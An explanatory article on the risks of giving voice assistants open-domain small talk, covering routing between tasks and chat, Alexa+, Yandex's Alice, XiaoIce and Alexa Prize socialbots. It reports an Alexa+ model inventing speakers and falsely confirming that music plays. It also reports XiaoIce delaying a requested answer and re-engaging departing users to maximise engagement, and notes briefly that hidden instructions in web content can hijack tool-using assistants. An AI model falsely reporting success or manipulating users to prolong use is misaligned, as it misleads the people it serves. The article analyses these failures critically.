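# Risks of adding open-domain small talk to voice assistants

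## What small talk adds to a voice assistant

A voice assistant is a program that people operate by speaking to a phone, a car or a speaker with built-in microphones. Apple released Siri in 2011, and in November 2014 Amazon launched the Echo, a speaker that could pick out words from across a noisy room. These assistants carry out requests such as setting timers, playing songs, reading out forecasts and switching off lights. Several makers have also given them small talk, which is open-ended conversation with no task to complete. Engineers often call it chit-chat, or "open-domain" chit-chat when any topic may come up. Small talk is an awkward fit for a system designed for commands, which is easiest to see by following one command through the system.

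### From wake word to weather report

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) traces a request much like "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park?" The microphones are already on before the person speaks. Software on the device compares the sound in the room with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, in this case "Alexa". Until it finds a match, it keeps only a short stretch of audio in memory and continually overwrites it. When it finds one, a light ring turns blue and the device streams audio to Amazon's servers, including the fraction of a second before the wake word. More powerful software there checks for the wake word again, and processing stops if it finds no match.

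Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. It produces several candidates, such as "what is the weather in menlo park" and "watt is the whether in men lo park", each with a confidence score, and the system uses the one with the highest score. Next, an intent classifier predicts which task, if any, the user wants, in this case "Weather". Other components pick out "Menlo Park" as the place and look up a location code that a weather service can use.

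*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), an account of Amazon's toolkit for outside developers, compares the intent to a function in computer code and the details, which it calls slots, to the function's parameters. A function takes a fixed set of inputs, runs, returns something and ends.

The request now goes to a task skill, a component that carries out one kind of request. Alexa had over 25,000 of them by November 2017. The weather skill fetches the forecast from its data source and puts it into a sentence, and speech synthesis turns the sentence into audio. The speaker plays the audio and goes back to waiting for the wake word. Amazon notes that for many skills, the interaction ends there. Anyone can check the forecast's accuracy with a thermometer.

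### "I feel sad"

If the same person says "I feel sad", the wake word and speech recognition work as before, but the later steps have little to work with. The sentence names no function and contains no place or date to extract, and no database holds the answer. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reports that assistants of that generation often defaulted to a web search when they could not answer a request directly, which is a poor reply to someone who has just said they feel sad.

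Longer remarks are harder still. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who went to a Justin Bieber concert, thought he was great but the crowd was not, and wonders whether to go next time. That remark combines a report, an opinion and a request for an opinion, so a classifier that looks for a single intent will miss most of it. The system also has to keep track of what people have already said, because many replies are plausible at each turn and two people with the same background can end up in quite different conversations. Small talk also changes the timing. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) lists longer recognition timeouts and a different method for deciding when a speaker has finished among the tools that Amazon gave to developers of chat programs.

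In September 2017, a screenshot spread on the Russian-speaking internet showing two assistants' replies to "I feel sad". Google Assistant replied, "I wish I had arms so I could give you a hug." Alice (Alisa in Russian), the assistant of the search company Yandex, replied, "No one said life was about having fun." Longreads' *Should We Really Confide in Siri* (2018) quotes both replies from an essay by Polina Aronson and Judith Duportail.

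Most people will prefer one of these replies to the other, but neither is wrong in the way a forecast can be. How good a reply is depends on taste, culture and, above all, the speaker. The intent classifier receives only the words, so it can't distinguish a bored teenager from a person in despair when both use the same three words.

It is also unclear when small talk should stop. A conversation can end once the assistant gives a forecast, but a reply to "I feel sad" tends to lead to more talk. Shum and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, write that task assistants aim to finish the job and end the conversation as quickly as possible, whereas social chatbots take their time, offer perspectives and bring up new topics to keep it going. Adding small talk to an assistant therefore adds a component whose aim conflicts with that of the rest of the system.

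### Three ways of combining chat and tasks

Microsoft's XiaoIce started as a chatbot, released in China in May 2014 on messaging platforms such as WeChat. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its main goal as being an AI companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. XiaoIce gained more than 230 task skills in about five years, and its makers counted over 660 million users in five countries. In one conversation from the paper, a user is nervous about a company singing contest. The conversation moves to a favorite band, XiaoIce plays a song, and a few turns later it offers to notify the user when concert tickets go on sale. Designing for companionship can also affect how the assistant handles tasks. In an example from Shum and colleagues, a user asks for the time, and XiaoIce, which has the answer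 available, first replies with something else to draw the user into a longer chat.

Yandex, by contrast, built free conversation into Alice, an everyday assistant for a whole national market. It released a test version in May 2017 and officially launched Alice on October 10, 2017, with search, weather, news, maps and music. Shortly before the launch, it added a neural network "chit-chat" engine for conversations about anything, according to a company blog post at the time. The press release from Yandex (2017) presented Alice as the first conversational assistant "not restricted to a set of predefined scenarios", though the claim to be first is questionable because XiaoIce already had both chat and task skills. Alice had open conversation before it had timers and alarms, which Yandex's *An update on our intelligent assistant Alice* (2018) lists among the additions of the following six months.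 *Голосовые технологии* ("Voice technologies"), the slides from a 2019 talk by Krainov (2019), lists "Free Conversation" as a service alongside taxis, weather and the smart house.

Amazon kept the two further apart. On September 29, 2016, Amazon (2016) announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams to build a "socialbot", a program that makes small talk. The best team would win $500,000, and its university another $1 million if the bot could converse "coherently and engagingly" for 20 minutes. From May 8, 2017, any Alexa customer could say "Alexa, let's chat", hear a short announcement and then talk to one of 15 socialbots, chosen at random. Amazon supplied the speech recognition and the voice, and the students' software did everything in between. The 20-minute goal also required an average rating of 4 out of 5, and no team reached it in the first year. By the fifth contest,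 the teams had a language model with 20 billion parameters, but *Advancing open domain dialog* reports a best weekly average rating of 3.50 and a 90th-percentile conversation length of 9 minutes 8 seconds.

### Why makers wanted it

The most obvious reason to add small talk is that people enjoyed it. Yandex reported that users found the chat engine "surprisingly delightful". Arkady Volozh, the company's co-founder, told a conference in 2018 that he had thought Alice was another experiment, a demo, until the engineers saw how well it worked. Realnoe Vremya's *Arkady Volozh, Yandex* (2018) reports that he called it a miracle. Microsoft cites feedback from users who felt emotionally supported after talking to XiaoIce. These companies are all describing their own products, but their audiences are large enough that the evidence is hard to dismiss.

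Small talk also made a product stand out. Yandex advertised it as something the other major assistants lacked. Krainov's slides include a company survey of 1,200 people from June 2018 in which 75% named Alice unprompted, against 50% for Google Assistant and 45% for Siri. The survey doesn't show whether the chat engine caused that lead, because Alice was also in Yandex's search app and its navigation app, which had more than 18 million drivers a month.

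The third reason is data, and here the evidence is firmer. Small talk can teach a speech recognition model more about how people ramble than requests for the weather can. In *Alice Skills Platform*, Bilenko (2018), then Yandex's head of machine intelligence, wrote that talking to Alice had become a habit for many people and that their speech, with its noise, slang and dialects, was improving the company's speech recognition. Customers talked to the socialbots in Amazon's 2017 competition for more than 40,000 hours. Amazon's engineers added these utterances to the public data on which they had first trained a speech recognition model, and Khatri and colleagues report that the model's error rate on conversational speech fell by nearly 40% relative to the first version.

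### The same voice for everything

Assistants that run on large language models, which compose text on almost any subject, now combine conversation with practical tasks. One example is Amazon's Alexa+. *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (Quintet, 2026) calls it significantly more conversational than the old Alexa. Amazon's *Alexa+ at your fingertips* promises that it will answer questions on any topic and then act on the answers, from scheduling to booking services.

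Stand-alone chatbots can also insult people or give them bad advice, but their users have chosen to chat and usually read the replies alone on a screen. A voice assistant makes small talk in the same voice it uses to give correct forecasts and respond to requests to turn off the lights. The media scholar Simone Natale describes Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant as each being one and many at the same time, with separate programs behind a single character. Listeners can't tell from the voice which program is answering. In 2018, Alice used the same voice for temperatures from a weather service and remarks from a neural network trained on millions of dialogues from books and the internet.

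Trust in an assistant's task skills may carry over to its small talk. Zhou and colleagues argue that task skills shorten conversations at first but make XiaoIce a more trustworthy companion, which strengthens its bond with the user over time. They offer this as a reason for the design and do not measure trust directly. If they are right, users may also assume a chat module is reliable because the weather skill has been. The Alexa Prize had some protection against this, because customers heard an announcement before each chat and the bot introduced itself as a socialbot, although it still spoke with Alexa's speech synthesis.

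Other people in the room can also hear a voice assistant's small talk. The Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) records a speech by Amazon's regional manager Gianmaria Visconti at Alexa+'s launch in Japan in October 2026. He said that most AI products are personal and start with a phone, while Alexa+ should be open to everyone at home by voice alone, including children with homework and older people with medicines to remember. This shared access is a benefit, but it also means that the assistant often cannot know who is within earshot. A six-year-old may hear a joke that suits the adult who asked for it. XiaoIce's makers faced a similar problem when they moved to voice, and added one classifier to estimate a speaker's age and gender and another to tell whether a person is talking to the bot or to somebody else.

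Many of these devices have no screen, although the range Amazon (2026) announced in October includes a 16-inch display. In Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*, Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, presented the lack of a results page as an advantage. He said a search engine returns ten links for the user to choose from, while Alexa picks the best action itself. This is plainly better for a song or a timer, but a listener who asks an open question gets one spoken answer, with no visible source and nothing to compare it with.

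The assistant can also act on what people say. By Amazon's count, customers in Japan alone used Alexa for more than 2.6 billion smart-home operations in the year before the launch. Someone who says "it's freezing in here" may be grumbling to the family, making conversation with the assistant or asking it to turn up the heating, and the software has to select an interpretation before it can do anything.

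## How a request is sent to a task or to small talk

Routing is the step in which a voice assistant chooses which component will handle a request. It happens after speech recognition and before the assistant replies, so users usually notice a routing mistake only when they get an odd reply. For example, if someone says "It's freezing in here," the small-talk component might reply with a joke about winter, while a task component might turn up the heat.

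Three kinds of routing error matter to users: a command can get banter for an answer, a passing remark can trigger an unwanted action, and a serious question can get a chatty reply. How often each happens depends a good deal on the assistant's architecture. Yandex's early Alice sent a request to the small-talk module if it matched no task. Microsoft's XiaoIce used one dialogue manager for both chat and tasks. Amazon's Alexa Prize required users to say a phrase to start a chat, and newer assistants leave most of the choice to a language model.

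### Small talk as the leftover

54origins' *how alice works*, an undated summary by an outside site, describes Alice's early pipeline. The speech recognizer passes its text to an intent classifier, which uses the nearest-neighbors method to compare the new sentence with stored, labeled examples and give it the label of the closest ones. "Will I need an umbrella tomorrow?" is close to other questions about the weather, so the classifier can label it with some confidence.

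If no stored example is close enough, the sentence goes to another classifier, which decides whether to search the web. If it decides not to, the sentence goes to the small-talk module, which has to find a reply that suits the conversation so far.

When a sentence does match a task, a tagger marks the useful details in it, such as a place or a date. The tagger keeps several likely readings and re-weights them based on the conversation. The dialogue manager, which tracks the conversation, then fills in a form with the details the user has supplied and uses the finished form to produce the response. According to 54origins, this manager contained no machine learning. That fits Krainov's 2019 advice to builders of call-center robots. Krainov, who ran Yandex's machine intelligence lab, said simple rules were still more stable than machine learning for most parts of a dialogue.

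The form also lets the system keep the context of a request for a short time. In an example from Yandex, a user asks for the weather in Moscow and then says, "And what about Peter?" Peter is slang for St. Petersburg. Because the weather form is still open, Alice treats the question as a request to change the city and gives the forecast for St. Petersburg. Without the form, the question would look like gossip about a man named Peter.

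The only source for the exact order of the two classifiers is 54origins, which is second-hand. Krainov's slides include an intent-recognition stage, but they list free conversation as one service among many, so it is unclear whether free conversation still received only the requests that matched no task by 2019.

If small talk handled every request that nothing else matched, it also received commands in unusual wording and commands for which Yandex had not yet built a skill. Alice could chat before it could set a timer, so in the autumn of 2017 a request for a ten-minute timer had no timer intent to match. Unless the search classifier identified it as a search query, the small-talk module had to reply.

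When an assistant without small talk can't match a request to a task, it can only apologize, which prompts the person to rephrase or give up. A small-talk module nearly always has a reply. It might answer "Remind me about the oven" with a cheerful remark about cooking, and someone already leaving the kitchen could think the reminder was set.

The yes-or-no classifier determines whether a serious question is treated as conversation. Someone who asks whether rice is safe to eat after a night on the counter needs a web search or something better. If the classifier labels the question as conversation, the reply comes from a module designed only to produce replies that fit the conversation, so it will be correct only by luck.

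### Twenty-three errors in a thousand

If a household says 1,000 things to its assistant, 900 of them might be commands and 100 chat. If, for illustration, the router sends 2% of the commands to small talk and 5% of the chat to a task skill, it misroutes 18 commands and 5 chat remarks.

| | Goes to a task skill | Goes to small talk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Chat remarks | 5 | 95 | 100 |
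| Total | 887 | 113 | 1,000 |

The router misroutes a smaller share of commands than of chat, but most of its 23 errors in 1,000 utterances are commands because commands are nine times as common. At 20 utterances a day, the household would reach 1,000 in 50 days and see an error about every other day.

Of the 113 utterances that reach the small-talk module, 18 (about 16%) are commands, so the module needs some way to recognize these commands and send them back.

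The five remarks mistaken for commands do as much harm in total as the 18 commands mistaken for small talk if each one is 3.6 times as bad for the user as having to repeat a command. An unwanted song probably isn't that bad, but an unwanted purchase or an unlocked door is far worse.

The number of routing errors also depends on the mix of commands and remarks. Suppose the household comes to enjoy talking to its assistant, and the 1,000 utterances become 500 commands and 500 remarks. At the same error rates, the router would send 10 commands to small talk and 25 remarks to tasks. Popular small talk can therefore make unwanted actions more common even if the router gets no worse.

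A maker can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how sure the router must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that an utterance is a command, *A* the cost of acting on a remark that was only chat, and *B* the cost of chatting in answer to a command. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and chatting has an expected cost of *pB*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

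If mistakenly carrying out a task is as bad as mistakenly replying with small talk, the assistant should act when it is more than 50% likely that the user wants a task done. If the mistaken action is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. Switching on a lamp and placing a shopping order therefore need different thresholds. A single threshold for the whole assistant will either send too many lamp requests to small talk or place too many unwanted orders.

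The assistant can also ask a short question, such as "Shall I order it?" Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 0.5, with *A* at 9 and *B* at 1. Asking then has the lowest expected penalty whenever *p* is between 50% and about 94%. Users would find it annoying to be asked this often about lamps, but it is reasonable for purchases.

If no task skill exists for the rice question, a router that sends it to small talk has done what its designers intended, so the case counts as one of the 95 successes in this table.

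### XiaoIce's manager

XiaoIce chats by default, and tasks interrupt the chat. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy with two levels. The upper level picks a skill at each turn, and that skill's own lower-level policy picks the reply. They model this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Each skill is an "option", a group of actions that can run for several turns. The state is the conversation so far, and the reward comes from the user's responses.

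The manager uses the user's latest words and a tracker, which stores every utterance and reply in the session, along with the names and emotions that other modules have detected. The tracker starts each session empty. The software also rewrites the user's sentence so that it makes sense on its own. In the conversation about the singing contest, XiaoIce offers to send a song and the user says "Okay". The software rewrites this as "Okay, send The Time Machine", which a music skill can act on.

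XiaoIce sends text to Core Chat, its general conversation skill, unless something triggers another skill. Triggers can be keyword rules or trained models. For example, "XiaoIce, what is the weather today" starts the weather skill. A photo of food can start a skill that recognizes the dish and makes recommendations, and extremely negative sentiment can start one that comforts the user. When several triggers fire at once, XiaoIce chooses a skill based on the triggers' confidence scores, preset priorities and the session's context.

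It also tends to keep the running skill active until that skill finishes, because Zhou and colleagues want to avoid frequent switching. This helps halfway through a ticket purchase, when only the ticket skill can interpret "two" or "Friday". But it can also keep people in a skill they are trying to leave. If somebody breaks off the purchase to say "my brother's had an accident", the running skill is still set up to receive a number of seats. The comforting skill gets the turn only if its score and priority outweigh the running skill's advantage.

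Ordinary commands have a weakness similar to the one in Alice. A request that contains no keyword and scores too low on the trained triggers stays in Core Chat and gets a conversational reply. The user may then rephrase it, which adds a turn to the session. XiaoIce's makers tune the whole policy for long-term engagement, with turns per session as a main measure, so this routing error can look like a small success, at least in the short run.

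Core Chat has its own smaller router, a topic manager that decides when to change the subject. It uses a boosted tree, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees. Its cues include a fallback reply (a prewritten answer for when XiaoIce finds no acceptable one), a reply that only repeats the user, and bland input such as "OK", "I see" or "go on". Zhou and colleagues trained it on 50,000 hand-labeled conversations. In a month-long comparison, it raised the average length of Core Chat sessions by 0.5 turns.

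In the singing-contest conversation, the user says "Ah! Boring" and, a little later, mentions planning to go to bed. XiaoIce brings up a song. Zhou and colleagues present this as an example of the topic manager re-engaging a user who was about to leave. A household assistant might take "I am going to bed" as a cue to switch off the lights and be quiet. A more accurate classifier would not resolve this difference, because the right route for the sentence depends on what the maker wants from the conversation.

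### "Let's chat"

In Amazon's Alexa Prize, users had to ask explicitly for a chat to start small talk. Ram and colleagues write that a notice before each chat explained how to stop. Alexa picked a socialbot without telling the user which one. When the user said "stop", the chat ended and Alexa asked for a rating from one to five and for comments.

Outside the chat, this arrangement prevents nearly all of the 18 misrouted commands in the example, because the assistant doesn't consider a socialbot for a request like "turn off the lights" unless the person has first said "let's chat". The notice also lowers users' expectations before the socialbot says anything strange.

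During a chat, the students' software handled every remark, so "turn off the lights" would reach a program with no connection to the lamps. That program could at best suggest leaving the chat first. Interface designers call this a mode error, which happens when the same input does different things in different modes and the person loses track of which mode is on. A screen can show the mode the whole time, but a spoken notice is over in seconds, and the socialbot that follows it speaks with Alexa's voice. Anyone who says "I feel sad" without first using the phrase that starts the chat still gets the ordinary assistant.

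The socialbots also needed routers, to choose among topics. *MIPT DREAM* describes one such bot. Its annotators label the input and fetch background from sources such as Wikipedia or the news. A skill selector then runs some of the bot's skills, and a response selector picks one of their replies. The bot can therefore compare finished replies before choosing one, which is an advantage over a router that has only the user's words to go on. Discarding the other replies does no harm, but an assistant can't always compare task skills this way, because running one may already have carried out an action, such as turning on the oven.

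Yandex also used a separate mode when it first gave Alice a large language model. In May 2023, people reached the new model, YandexGPT, by saying "Alice, let's get creative!" to a phone, speaker or television. Yandex warned that Alice might occasionally make factual errors while the technology was in beta. Because users had to say the phrase to start the model, someone who only wanted to set an alarm had little reason to use it.

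### One model that talks and acts

Alice's ordinary assistant has since begun to handle loosely worded requests too. www1.ru's *Alice, we should tidy up* (2026), a news item based on information from Yandex, gives smart-home examples. "Alice, it's time to tidy up" starts the robot vacuum, and "Alice, it's too dark" adjusts the lights. A request can include an exception, as in "turn off the lights everywhere except the kitchen".

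The method is tool calling, in which a language model breaks the sentence into steps and issues structured instructions that make another program act. Six weeks earlier, www1.ru's *Yandex Launches Major Update to Alice and Stations* (2025) reported that Yandex was using tool calling for harder weather questions, such as whether it would snow on January 1.

In this design, the model can reply in words, issue a tool call or do both, so no single step separates tasks from chat. That should fix many of the 18 misrouted commands, because a request no longer has to resemble a stored example. The bigger risk is that the model will treat ordinary remarks as requests. If "it's too dark" counts as a request, a complaint about winter afternoons may count as one too. The assistant may also respond when a parent tells a daughter named Alice, "Alice, it's time to tidy up." Yandex offers such families a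 different wake phrase.

A command can also rely on an answer from the conversation. After asking how hot the water should be for black tea, a user can say "Turn on the kettle to that temperature". This is convenient, but a wrong answer then leads to a wrong setting on an appliance. With tea, that would at worst spoil a cup. All these examples come from the company, and they show what Alice can do, but not how often it succeeds.

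When Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, it said that language models are great for conversations but don't by themselves support APIs, the interfaces through which one program operates another. Its solution was a set of "experts", which Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices and services, defined as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions" that get particular jobs done (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

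Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, described the steps at Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2025. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a machine-made transcript of the talk, so individual words may be wrong. In Tran's main example, a colleague, Sai Rupanagudi, wants Alexa to tell him on any day when nobody has fed his dog Daisy by noon. The model first chooses an expert, which could plausibly be notifications, reminders or the calendar. It then picks one of that expert's functions, works out which details the function needs, and finds values for them, such as the time, the condition, how often to check and whom to tell.

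Tran argues that the choice of expert is probably the most important and most difficult step, because the system can hardly recover from a mistake there. If each of the four choices is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). Out of 900 requests like Daisy's, about 70 would fail somewhere. Most commands are much simpler than hers. Older assistants also had several steps, but a developer had fixed most of them in advance, while here the model works them out each time.

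In early attempts to improve accuracy, the team's engineers added examples of which function suits which sentence to the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. This helped at first, but accuracy fell as they added more examples to fix more bugs, because the examples crowded the prompt and sometimes contradicted one another. A list of the lamps in a house helps with "turn on the lights", but it made the model worse at playing music. Tran compares the work to squeezing a balloon. Separate skills have their own weaknesses, but a change to the lighting skill doesn't normally break music playback.

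### Speed against personality

People will wait while a chatbot types, but they expect a lamp to come on almost at once. Rupanagudi, who leads the product team, gives Alexa a couple of seconds at most to acknowledge a request as complicated as his. According to Tran, the models Amazon was using took several orders of magnitude longer to produce a token (a word or part of one) than to read one, so the team tried to have the model write as little as possible. Letting a model write out its reasoning can make its choices more accurate, but Tran advises against leaving this on in a live system because of the delay.

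Alexa+ can also save time by starting to choose an expert before the speaker has finished. The words "let me know when", for example, may already point toward reminders. In another method, a small, fast model picks an expert and work begins on that choice while a larger model handles the same request. This saves the user time if the two models' choices match. Otherwise, the system drops the small model's choice, but it may already have started to act. Tran therefore restricts this method to actions that are safe to repeat or possible to undo.

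Such shortcuts suit commands better than conversation. The first words of a command often identify it, but a story about a past event can start like a request.

According to Tran, tuning Alexa+ for accuracy and speed made it "more and more robotic", and it lost some of the character that people like in chatbots. The engineers responded by making the system a little less deterministic, so that the same input could again produce different outputs. "Alexa, I'm bored" may now bring an offer of music, a return to an earlier talk about travel, or a joke ("Hi, bored. I'm Alexa"), but "Turn on the lights" has to turn on the lights every time. Tran calls this balance incredibly challenging. Because Tran is one of the product's own engineers, this is good evidence that lively conversation and dependable commands compete inside a shared system, even when the language model is capable of both.

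Giving an assistant a personality also adds talk that users didn't ask for. Tran mentions that Alexa might tease the Yankees when answering a Red Sox fan. Listeners can't skip a joke as they could on a screen, so each one adds a delay, even on the tenth request of the evening.

### Music on a speaker that doesn't exist

The older weather skill fetched its forecast before putting it into a sentence. A language model can produce the sentence "Playing your music" whether or not music is playing. Rupanagudi describes a model that, when told "it looks dark in here", reasons at length about lights and then tries to switch on one the home does not have. In Tran's example, the model invents 67 speakers for a household that owns five, sends the music to one of the invented speakers, and treats the job as finished even though no music plays.

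A false confirmation may be the most troublesome error for the user because, unlike banter in answer to a command, it sounds right. Someone who asked for a reminder or a locked door may not find out about the failure until it matters. An accurate list of devices in the prompt helps, which is one reason Tran's team chose so carefully what to include. Makers can also let the assistant claim success only after the device has reported it.

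Amazon acknowledged in its launch description that language models give different answers to the same question and sometimes make things up. It considered this tolerable in some chat but unacceptable when controlling devices or reporting news. In an October analyst's note, *Amazon’s Alexa+ Challenges GPT and Gemini with Voice-First Design*, Blanchard (2025) still called the assistant's performance mixed and raised concerns about delay and reliability. The engineers' anecdotes and the analyst's verdict can't replace a measured error rate. They also age quickly. Tran stressed that the models available by the time of the talk were much better than those the team had started with.

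### More models, bigger actions

Alexa speaks in a single voice but routes requests to different models. "Alexa, stop" doesn't need a large language model, as Tran points out, and a small purpose-built model can answer questions about a school schedule that a parent has emailed to Alexa. For other requests, Amazon built a router that chooses among language models, including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. By mid-2026, Alexa was using more than 70 models.

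Yandex has also moved toward choosing a model automatically by how complex a request is, according to a September 2026 announcement in its *Press Releases* titled "Alice AI Now Decides How Much Intelligence a Task Needs". The rice question could go wrong again here. It is short and casually worded, and a router that treats short requests as easy might send it to a fast model that is good enough for small talk.

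Voice assistants can also take more kinds of action. If a company offers no API, Alexa+ can use its website as a person would. Yandex's Alice gained a booking agent for restaurants and other businesses in June 2026, and on November 13 Yandex announced one that makes phone calls. Web pages, emails and other outside content can contain hidden instructions, which a model with access to tools may follow as if they came from the user.

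A phone call also fails Tran's test for a safe guess, because nobody can undo it once the restaurant has picked up. In the formula above, *A* is now higher, so the threshold for acting should be higher too. An assistant that can only chat can treat "We should go for Italian sometime" as small talk, but one that can book a table should ask before booking.

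## How small-talk replies are produced

The small-talk module can retrieve a reply from a store of existing sentences or generate one word by word with a trained model. XiaoIce and several of the Alexa Prize socialbots did both, then used a ranker, a model that scores the candidates, to choose which reply the user heard. Much of what goes wrong in small talk can be traced to which replies the ranker scores highly.

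### The reply that fits best

54origins describes Alice's early small-talk module as a pair of encoders, neural networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). One encodes the conversation so far and the other encodes a candidate reply. The module prefers the reply whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the conversation's vector. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos(**c**, **r**) = (**c** · **r**) / (|**c**| |**r**|)

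The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. The answer is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. 54origins is the only source for these details and for the order of Alice's classifiers.

Suppose somebody says, "I'm sick of this diet, I just won't eat tomorrow." In this simplified example, a vector of two numbers represents each sentence. The first number measures how much the sentence is about food, and the second measures how friendly it sounds. The remark's vector is (4, 3), and every vector in the example has a length of 5. Real vectors have far more numbers, and usually nobody can say what each one stands for.

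| Candidate reply | Vector | **c** · **r** | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good for you, you'll feel so much lighter!" | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| "A whole day without food could make you faint." | (5, 0) | 20 | 0.80 |
| "Autumn is my favorite season." | (0, 5) | 15 | 0.60 |

The encouraging reply scores higher than the warning because it matches both the subject and the tone, while the warning sounds like a doctor. The numbers for subject and tone don't measure whether going without food is a good idea. Adding more numbers would help only if training led the network to represent that.

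Transcripts of real conversations contain only replies that somebody actually gave, so developers commonly make examples of wrong replies by pairing remarks with replies picked at random. These random replies are nearly always off topic. A network trained on them gets a lot of practice at rejecting off-topic replies and very little at telling good advice from bad advice on the same subject.

A big advantage of retrieval for a cautious maker is that staff can read the stored sentences in advance and delete any they don't like. However, according to lecture slides from Charles University (2023), such a system cannot produce a sentence it has never stored, and its replies are not very consistent. For instance, the assistant may give two different ages because it uses sentences from different people.

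### A store that fills itself

XiaoIce's main database holds pairs of remarks and replies. Zhou and colleagues first filled it with exchanges from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch in 2014, they added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. For each new remark, XiaoIce searches the database by keywords and by meaning and retrieves up to 400 candidate replies.

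Another store holds single sentences from public lectures and news reports. Searching it for the user's own words would tend to return sentences that merely repeat them, so the software adds related topics from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. For "Tell me about Beijing", it searches for Beijing together with the Great Wall and local snacks. The sentences it finds are longer and have more content than the other candidate replies, but Zhou and colleagues rate their overall quality below that of the paired replies.

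By the time of the paper, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. This keeps the style consistent, but a bad reply can also be stored and reused.

Copying alone does not make the problem grow. Let *e* be the share of bad replies among those from other sources, and let *s* show how often the system picks bad stored replies relative to their share of the store. If the store resembles recent output, the overall share of bad replies, *b*, settles where

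*b* = 0.3*e* + 0.7*sb*

If *e* is 2% and the system picks bad replies as often as they occur (*s* = 1), *b* is also 2%. If it picks them slightly more often than they occur, say *s* = 1.2, *b* rises to 3.75%. Filtering out half of the bad pairs before reuse would then lower *b* to about 1%. Zhou and colleagues filter the pairs, but they don't report how many bad ones remain or whether the ranker picks those disproportionately often. The risk depends on both, and only the system's maker could measure them.

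### One word at a time

No store covers everything people talk about, so XiaoIce also has a generator, which learned from the paired conversations. It estimates the probability of each possible next word, given the user's remark and the words of the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these:

*p*(reply | remark) = *p*(word 1 | remark) × *p*(word 2 | remark, word 1) × …

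In an example from Zhou and colleagues' paper, the user remarks on how much XiaoIce likes a singer, and the generator produces the reply "why not?" If "why" had a probability of 0.2, "not" after "why" 0.5, and stopping there 0.9, the whole reply would have a probability of 0.09. Each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, which favors short replies. The generator produces up to 20 candidate replies, and the paper reports that they are often well-formed but short.

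The formula measures how likely a reply is given the conversations in the training data, so a common falsehood can score high. It also doesn't keep a speaker's replies consistent. One generator without a fixed persona gave its age as 16, then as 18 when asked again in different words.

To make XiaoIce's answers more consistent, its makers added two persona vectors, one for the user (with details such as age, mood and interests) and one for XiaoIce's character, an 18-year-old girl. The software combines them and uses the result in calculating each word of a reply. When a user asked XiaoIce how old it had been the year before, it replied that it had wished to stay 18 forever. The persona made the answers consistent and funnier, but XiaoIce has no age, and made-up answers are harder to detect when they are consistent.

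In a separate test on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, a persona model was somewhat better at predicting the next word than a model without personas. Its replies also varied with the listener. For example, when it answered "Do you love me?" as Chandler speaking to Monica, it added an offer of marriage.

### Top marks for keeping people talking

The ranker then scores every candidate on how well it matches the latest remark, the conversation as a whole and the intended persona. For replies from the paired store, it also checks how closely the stored remark resembles the new one. XiaoIce picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold, so any weakness in the scoring affects all of them, not just the top one.

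The ranker learned from 50,000 conversations in which people had graded replies from 0 to 2. A reply graded 0 lacks empathy or relevance and is likely to end the conversation. A reply graded 1 is acceptable and likely to keep the conversation going. A reply graded 2 fits the persona, delights the user and is "likely to drive the conversation".

In one published training example, a user has stomach pain. The reply "Exercise is good for your health" gets a 0, asking whether the user has been drinking hot water gets a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets the top grade. That last reply is kind enough for someone with mild cramps, but it is the worst of the three for someone with appendicitis because it gives them a reason to wait. The scale has no grade for replies that are appealing but wrong. In another example, a user says "I feel so stupid". Advice to learn more gets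 a 1, and the remark that lots of smart people say the same gets a 2.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the system, all with the same ranker. Each version replied to the same test conversations (4,000 according to the text, 5,000 according to the table's caption), and three judges graded every reply.

| System | Graded 2 | Graded 1 | Graded 0 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from pairs | 22.1% | 42.9% | 35.0% | 0.87 |
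| Neural generator | 6.1% | 27.3% | 66.6% | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | 32.3% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 1.09 |

The generator was by far the weakest on its own, but adding it to retrieval cut the share of failed replies by about a third. The ranker had more replies to choose from, and the generator could produce replies on topics missing from the retrieval store. Almost a quarter of the hybrid's replies still failed, scoring 0. If failures were independent, about 93% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one.

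These grades also don't show how many replies were false or harmful. A reply like the one about stomach pain would count toward the 32.3%.

### Chirpy Cardinal

Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which competed in the Alexa Prize from December 2019 to June 2020, is the best-documented case of neural small talk with the public. Paranjape, See and colleagues explain in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* that it combined scripted text with neural generation. Its modules ran in parallel, and each could offer a reply with a priority. The system used the reply with the highest priority. If that reply left the user with nothing to answer, another module added a question, so one spoken turn could come from two modules.

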